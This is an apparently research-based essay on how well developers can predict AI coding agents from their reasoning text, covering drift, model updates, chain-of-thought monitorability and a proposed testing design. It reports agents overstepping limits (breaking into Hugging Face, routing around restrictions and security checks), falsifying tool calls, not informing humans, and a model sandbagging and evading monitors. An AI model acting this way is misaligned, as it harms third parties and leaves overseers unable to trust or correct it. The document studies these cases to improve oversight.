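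She could check the effect as with the note about the noon deadline, by rerunning the agent several times with the full history and several times with the summary. A simpler precaution is to read each summary as the agent writes it, since a missing instruction is easier to spot there than in the agent's later reasoning.

### Memory across sessions

The notes an agent keeps between sessions can change how it interprets a request. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) proposes that a model infers from past conversations what a user wants beyond the literal message. In this account, the inferences shape the model's replies, which then become material for further inferences. Over time, the replies depend more on this history and less on what the user has just written.

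In Yao's invented example, an exhausted employee repeatedly refuses to write a report that is due the next morning. The assistant has learned from earlier conversations how much the employee fears losing the job, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. Yao argues that such drift is hard to notice because the assistant may seem increasingly helpful and familiar. At the shop, "I will do what the developer asked" might at first refer to her latest message, and months later to what she usually wants, judging by the agent's notes. Yao offers no measurements, so how often this happens is unclear.

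In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows, each with several cooperating agents, over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. The projected success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how agents change, and its significance tests can't show whether deployed agents change in the same way.

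Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures into one score between 0 and 1. Consistency of responses, including the reasoning, has a weight of 0.30. Tool use and coordination between agents each have 0.25, and a group that includes errors and human interventions has 0.20. The index signals drift if it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. Suppose an agent's tool-use score falls to 0.4 while its reasoning and everything else stay perfectly stable:

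$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 1 = 0.85$$

Even if the tool-use score fell to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold, so there would be no alarm. Yet an agent that reasons as before but acts differently is the one most likely to surprise someone who relies on its reasoning. That person would learn more from separate scores for the agent's reasoning and its actions.

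The takeover experiments by Menon and colleagues are the closest measured evidence, since the models in them continued a pattern from a history they did not create. But those models had the full history in their context, while an agent with long-term memory usually sees a selection of notes, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in such an agent.

### A new version of the model

An update can suddenly change an agent's behavior. OpenAI reports that when its previous models met a restriction in their working environment, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model, designed for very long tasks, often kept trying. In one evaluation, OpenAI told this model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and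 published its results on GitHub after about an hour of attempts. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

Suppose an older and a newer version of an agent both write "The upload is blocked." A developer used to the older version would expect the agent to stop and ask her what to do. The newer version would be more likely to try again. If it did, her prediction would be wrong, even though the sentence was accurate and she had read it the way experience had taught her to.

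A new version can also be more cautious. OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Someone who used Sol's rate to predict a 48% chance of overreach in each of Astra's runs would have a Brier score of $0.48^2 \approx 0.23$, hardly better than the 0.25 for predicting 50% every time. But a model that never overreaches on one test may still do so in use. Even if a test has 300 independent cases and none goes wrong, the true rate could still be about 1%.

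The software around a model can matter as much to its behavior as the model's version. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. A developer who updates her coding tool but keeps the same model may therefore also need to recheck her expectations.

### Training that changes the reasoning text

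Training can also make reasoning text less informative, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper calls the text a "fragile" means of keeping watch on agents. Models can reveal their plans in it because they often need to work through hard problems in words, and they learned those words from human writing. If training rewards only correct results, the reasoning may drift away from ordinary language, since nothing keeps it understandable. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may keep the behaviour but stop mentioning it, as happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment with the emptied test. Training a model to give presentable final answers could have a similar effect, since the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer.

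A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitoring on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The overview doesn't explain why Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the result fits Korbak and colleagues' argument but doesn't confirm it.

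OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If the system that raised these flags relied partly on reasoning text, some of the reduction could reflect what Astra leaves out of its text. Even if the improvement is entirely real, a collaborator could be surprised more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old version misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 tasks and its reasoning gives a warning in 90% of those cases. A new version misbehaves in 10 and gives a warning in 60%:

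$$20 \times 0.10 = 2 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 0.40 = 4$$

Cases of misbehaviour without a warning have doubled, even though misbehaviour overall has halved. OpenAI's results don't show whether this is true of Astra. They concern whether a monitor can detect misconduct, and the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitor. Astra's reasoning may be as useful as Sol's for predicting a routine edit.

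### What agents wrote during real incidents

In real runs, agents sometimes state an unwanted aim openly. OpenAI describes a long-running model that ran into a security check while trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the check, so someone reading at that moment could have predicted another attempt. A person approving the actions one by one might not have seen where they were leading, because each could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it.

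A much larger set of records comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning text (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

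The researchers had AI analysts sort the stated aims of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Aim stated in the reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
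| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the system they were supposed to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They add that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing. Such a vague aim might help a reader predict that an agent would join the attack, but it is little help in predicting the agent's next command.

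Agents' stated doubts were a poor predictor of their actions. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A reader who saw only the doubts could not have told which agents would continue, and the decision itself came shortly before the action. Overall, the researchers found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

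Agents almost never considered telling a person what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent thought about it, and none of those agents did.

The reasoning text was sometimes more reliable than the record of actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, apparently as small experiments. They discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning and showed little interest in disguising that reasoning. A supervisor who saw only the actions, as *From Watching to Steering* recommends, would have had a false record in these cases.

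### When people read the reasoning

The main attack ran from 8 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's current system for monitoring reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Fortune (2026) lists much closer scrutiny of agents' reasoning among the improvements OpenAI has since made. The reasoning text therefore contained a warning, but no one could use it to anticipate the attack without reading it.

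Wijk and colleagues agreed the terms of their investigation with OpenAI on 29 July, more than two weeks after the main attack. Even then, they could not read everything. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. At only one million each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need

$$\frac{10^9}{250 \times 60} \approx 67{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

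or more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These analysts made errors, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, makes the related point that detecting trouble in a single record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them.

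The transcripts also came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so they can't show how often similar reasoning leads to harmless behaviour. Suppose 80 of 100 agents that joined an attack had written "this may be out of scope", and 1,000 of 10,000 agents in ordinary runs had too. Only 80 of the 1,080 agents that wrote it, or about 7%, would have joined an attack. Someone who studied only the 100 attackers might wrongly conclude that the phrase strongly predicts an attack.

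Reading a record afterwards is also easier than predicting the agent's next action. An investigator knows that an attack followed, so she can search for the sentences that point to it and ignore hundreds of plans the agent abandoned. Wijk and colleagues also could not test their interpretation by rerunning the main model, because they had no access to it. OpenAI replayed some of its earlier incidents with new safeguards, but it notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same action.

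Researchers could turn such records into a fair prediction test. They would mix transcripts from incidents with transcripts from uneventful runs, cut each one off before the decisive action, and hide the outcome. Readers would then estimate how likely the agent was to go beyond its task in the next 50 steps. To test for drift, researchers should cut the same run at early and late points, and include runs from both older and newer versions of the model. If readers' forecasts were less accurate at the later cuts, as measured by Brier scores, while the reasoning stayed just as easy to follow, it would have become less useful for predicting what the agent does.

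## How collaborators' expectations change, and how to track them

Agents drift, and the expectations of the people who work with them change too. Sanchez and colleagues describe a mental model as a person's internal picture of a system, which the person builds by using the system and relies on to predict its behaviour. They list how to capture changes in mental models over time as an open question. According to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, people who tried commercial agents built their mental models mostly from results, because the software gave them few clear cues beforehand.

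After two months, the developer at the shop may predict an edit correctly because she has seen the agent make similar edits, regardless of its stated reasoning. To find out how much the reasoning still helps her, a researcher has to measure separately what she has learned from experience.

### Learning an agent's habits

In an early experiment on this kind of learning, 50 practice items with feedback taught people to predict a model's answers to questions about photographs. In an earlier report of that work, *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) also asked people whether the model would answer correctly. People who had never seen it at work expected a correct answer 75% of the time, but it was right about 62% of the time. They expected it to count well, though it was poor at counting.

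Practice with feedback raised the accuracy of these success-or-failure predictions from 62.7% to about 75.8%. Always predicting success would have scored 58.3%. Accuracy in predicting the exact answer rose more, by 30 points, but it started much lower. Only 28 people took part in the comparisons with and without feedback, so the sizes of both gains are uncertain.

The form of practice also mattered. People who practised on single photographs later predicted the model's answers to single photographs 51.1% of the time, compared with 41.6% for those who practised on groups of 4 to 16 photographs to which the model had given the same answer. Those who practised on groups had guessed the shared answer 68.7% of the time during practice, so seeing a pattern in a group was easier than applying it to a new case. A developer who reads a list of her agent's habits may likewise predict its next action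 less well than one who has guessed individual actions and seen the results.

People have to generalise from the few tasks they have seen a language model do to a huge range of others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a program to predict them from the text of the questions.

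Such generalisations can make a better model worse to use. In an example by Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler, single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model's successes may trust it with all mathematics and get more wrong answers from it than from the weaker model. When Vafa and colleagues combined their data with real models' answers, they concluded that short interactions make people overconfident about the largest models, and that this overconfidence does harm where mistakes are serious. Their participants estimated whether unnamed, hypothetical models would answer correctly, so the study doesn't show how well people predict an agent's actions. But the developer could make the same mistake if she saw her agent repair a difficult rounding bug and stopped checking its easy edits.

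Experience also changes how people read a model's words. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), the same participants relied on statements of moderate certainty 49% of the time when a usually confident model made them, and 54% of the time when a usually unconfident one did. If the shop's agent normally sounds sure of itself, "I think the rounding is the cause" may make the developer more cautious, while a colleague who has never used the agent sees no warning in it.

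When several agents work together, people also borrow expectations from human organisations. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who were early users of multi-agent tools. The developers thought of these systems as teams of specialists, such as assistants and reviewers. They also described errors that spread from one agent to the next and agents that fell into unpredictable, unproductive loops. The developers wanted to see what passed between the agents so they could trace an error to its source.

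The team metaphor may mislead people. Someone who calls an agent "the reviewer" may expect it to question a suspicious edit as a human reviewer would, but the agent might pass the edit on. Naik and colleagues did not ask the developers to predict anything, so it is unclear whether the metaphor helps or hurts prediction. The developers also build such tools for a living, so newcomers probably know less about how the agents behave.

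### Updates that break expectations

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned she can trust it with elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she accepts those errors.

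They measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score. If $h_1$ is the old version and $h_2$ the new one, then

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. The score counts all new errors equally, so it would be high in the doctor's case. Suppose the old version is right about 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one about 980, and that the new version's 20 errors all concern elderly patients whom the old version got right. The doctor has stopped checking those cases, but the score is still $930/950 \approx 0.98$.

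Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game in which players worked with an AI assistant called Marvin to find defective objects. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting would have earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

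Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the remaining errors all fell within the old pattern, for example only on small blue squares, and these players earned more than those who had no update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and they earned less than players who kept the less accurate version.

A worst case shows how an improvement can do this. A player who has learned the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 of every 100 recommendations and earns $80 \times 4 = 320$ cents. If all 15 of the new version's errors fall among those 80, she earns

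$$65 \times 4 - 15 \times 16 = 20 \text{ cents}$$

until she notices. The players did adapt, and their results levelled off again. But they learned after every round whether they had been right. A developer may not find out for weeks that an edit she approved was wrong.

Ordinary retraining often produces such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained six pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk or deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first classifier in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second performed better in all six pairs, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

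These systems only make recommendations, and the score measures whether those are right. For an agent, the corresponding measure is whether the developer's predictions still hold. An update could make her predictions wrong without causing any errors, for example if the new version makes correct repairs in a different order. Her predictions could also stay accurate while the agent keeps making the same mistakes. Tracking her expectations therefore requires recording her predictions as well as the agent's success rate.

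### What approvals and interruptions show

Companies already record how often people let an agent proceed, which looks like a similar measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this in its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% after about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*.

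Experienced users may interrupt more because they know when the agent needs watching, so they let it run and step in at the right moments. Interruptions could also rise just because people have changed their method, since someone who approves each action by hand can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. In text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic suggests that trust is growing. It adds that manual approval is the default, so part of the shift away from it may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stopped after ten.

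Approving more often is even weaker evidence of better prediction, because people can approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97% for single permission requests. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

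Approval of dangerous commands rose from about 83% to 95% as testers gained experience with the agent, which doesn't show that they got better at predicting its actions. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Careless testers may have clicked through more requests and so be overrepresented in the later figure. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The rise nevertheless fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

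People are much more selective about plans, and reject 39% of them. But a user who rejects a plan because she wanted something else may still have predicted it exactly.

How much work people hand over at a time is equally ambiguous. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. The experts may have had a better idea of what the agent would do, or their more precise instructions may have left less to predict. Claude rated users' expertise in the task's subject, not their familiarity with the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so a collaborator mainly has to predict how the agent will do the task, such as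 which files it will change.

People's impressions also improve with use, whether or not their predictions do. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants found the chatbot more competent and useful with each session in every condition.

### A test to repeat during a deployment

Repeated tests can directly measure whether the developer is getting better at predicting her agent. The design below is a proposal that combines methods the studies above used separately.

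1. **Random stops.** A program chooses the stopping points in advance, because the developer might pick moments when the next action was obvious.
2. **Predictions with and without reasoning.** The developer predicts the next action and gives a probability, as in any forward test. At a random half of the stops she sees the agent's latest reasoning, cut off before it announces an action, and at the other half she sees none of its reasoning.
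3. **Fixed reference tasks.** The researcher keeps copies of, say, 100 situations from past work, with the files and history exactly as they were. Each version of the agent continues from the same copies several times, so a change in its actions can't come from a change in the work.
4. **Fresh readers.** At every round, people who know the code but have never used the agent predict its actions at the same stops. They need to be new each time, because 50 practice items may be enough to teach them its habits.

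The test should run in the first week, then at regular intervals and after every update to the model or the software around it. Developers who let the agent take a dozen actions at a time unattended could also predict what it will do over the whole stretch. The record could also include whether the developer had predicted each command she approved, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

A round of testing with 200 predictions in each condition takes 400 stops, or nearly seven hours at a minute per stop. A team could share the stops, but the analysis would then have to allow for differences between people. Asking the developer for two predictions at every stop, one before she reads the reasoning and one after, would halve the number of stops, but she might stick to her first answer.

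### What the results would separate

Suppose the developer takes the test in weeks 1 and 8, and again after a model update. The figures are invented:

| Round | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 55% | 70% | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Week 8 | 75% | 76% | 1 | −7 to 9 |
| After the update | 50% | 66% | 16 | 6 to 26 |

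If the predictions are independent, each gain has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test can't detect a gain of 1 point. The week 8 result is compatible with the reasoning still helping by several points or doing some harm. An experiment would need about 29,000 predictions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 75% to 76%. The drop in the gain from 15 points to 1 is easier to detect, but its interval of about 1 to 27 points only just excludes zero.

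The developer's accuracy with the reasoning rose from 70% to 76%, a change that could easily be chance. Her accuracy without it rose by 20 points, which a test given only with the reasoning would have missed. By week 8 she was predicting from what she had learned of the agent's habits, such as running the whole test suite after each edit, and the latest reasoning added little to what she already expected.

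The reasoning removed a third of her errors in week 1 ($15/45$) and 4% in week 8 ($1/25$), so having fewer errors left to correct doesn't fully explain the smaller gain. But if the agent's own randomness limits any reader to about 80% accuracy, she could have gained only 5 points in week 8.

The developer's scores alone can't show that she learned anything, since the work may have become more routine. The fresh readers' scores in week 8 help to decide:

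| Fresh readers in week 8, without and with reasoning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 55% and 70% | The developer learned the agent's habits. The reasoning is as informative as before, but she no longer needs it. |
| 75% and 76% | The agent's actions became easier for anyone to predict, so there is no sign that she learned its habits. |
| 55% and 56% | She learned the habits, and the reasoning also became less informative. |

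Even in the first case, the reasoning may have been useful to her, because reading it for eight weeks may have taught her the habits she now uses without it. Comparing her with a colleague who worked from the action log alone for the same period would show how much the reasoning contributed. She also learns from the test itself, because she makes hundreds of predictions and then sees what the agent does. Comparing her with a second colleague, who uses the agent normally and takes the test only in week 8, would show how much she learns from it.

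After the update, her accuracy without reasoning falls by 25 points to 50%, which is 5 points below week 1, though that 5-point difference could be chance. Her old habits no longer fit the agent, and reading its reasoning recovers part of the lost accuracy. The reference tasks can confirm that the agent itself changed. If the old version stopped and asked for help in 18 of 20 continuations from the same blocked upload, and the new one does so in 5 of 20, a change in the work can't explain the difference.

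They also allow a version of Bansal and colleagues' score for predictions. Suppose that in week 8 the developer predicted the next action in all 100 reference situations without seeing the reasoning, and 75 predictions were right. The researcher then runs the new version from the same situations. If 48 of those 75 predictions are still right, the update's compatibility with her expectations is

$$\frac{48}{75} = 0.64$$

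The agent's randomness will change some actions even without an update, so a second run of the old version gives a baseline. If 68 of the 75 predictions hold on that run, the baseline is 0.91, and most of the fall comes from the update. Before installing the new version, the team can calculate this and check which of her 27 broken predictions involve dangerous actions.

A team that saw only the week 8 results might decide to stop reading the reasoning. In this example, it would lose little accuracy before the update but 16 points after it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that every major update should come with a new period of familiarisation. The developer could predict the new version's actions in 50 recorded situations, see the results, and read its reasoning closely until her accuracy without the reasoning recovers. The researcher would need to keep those situations out of later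 tests because the developer would already know the answers.
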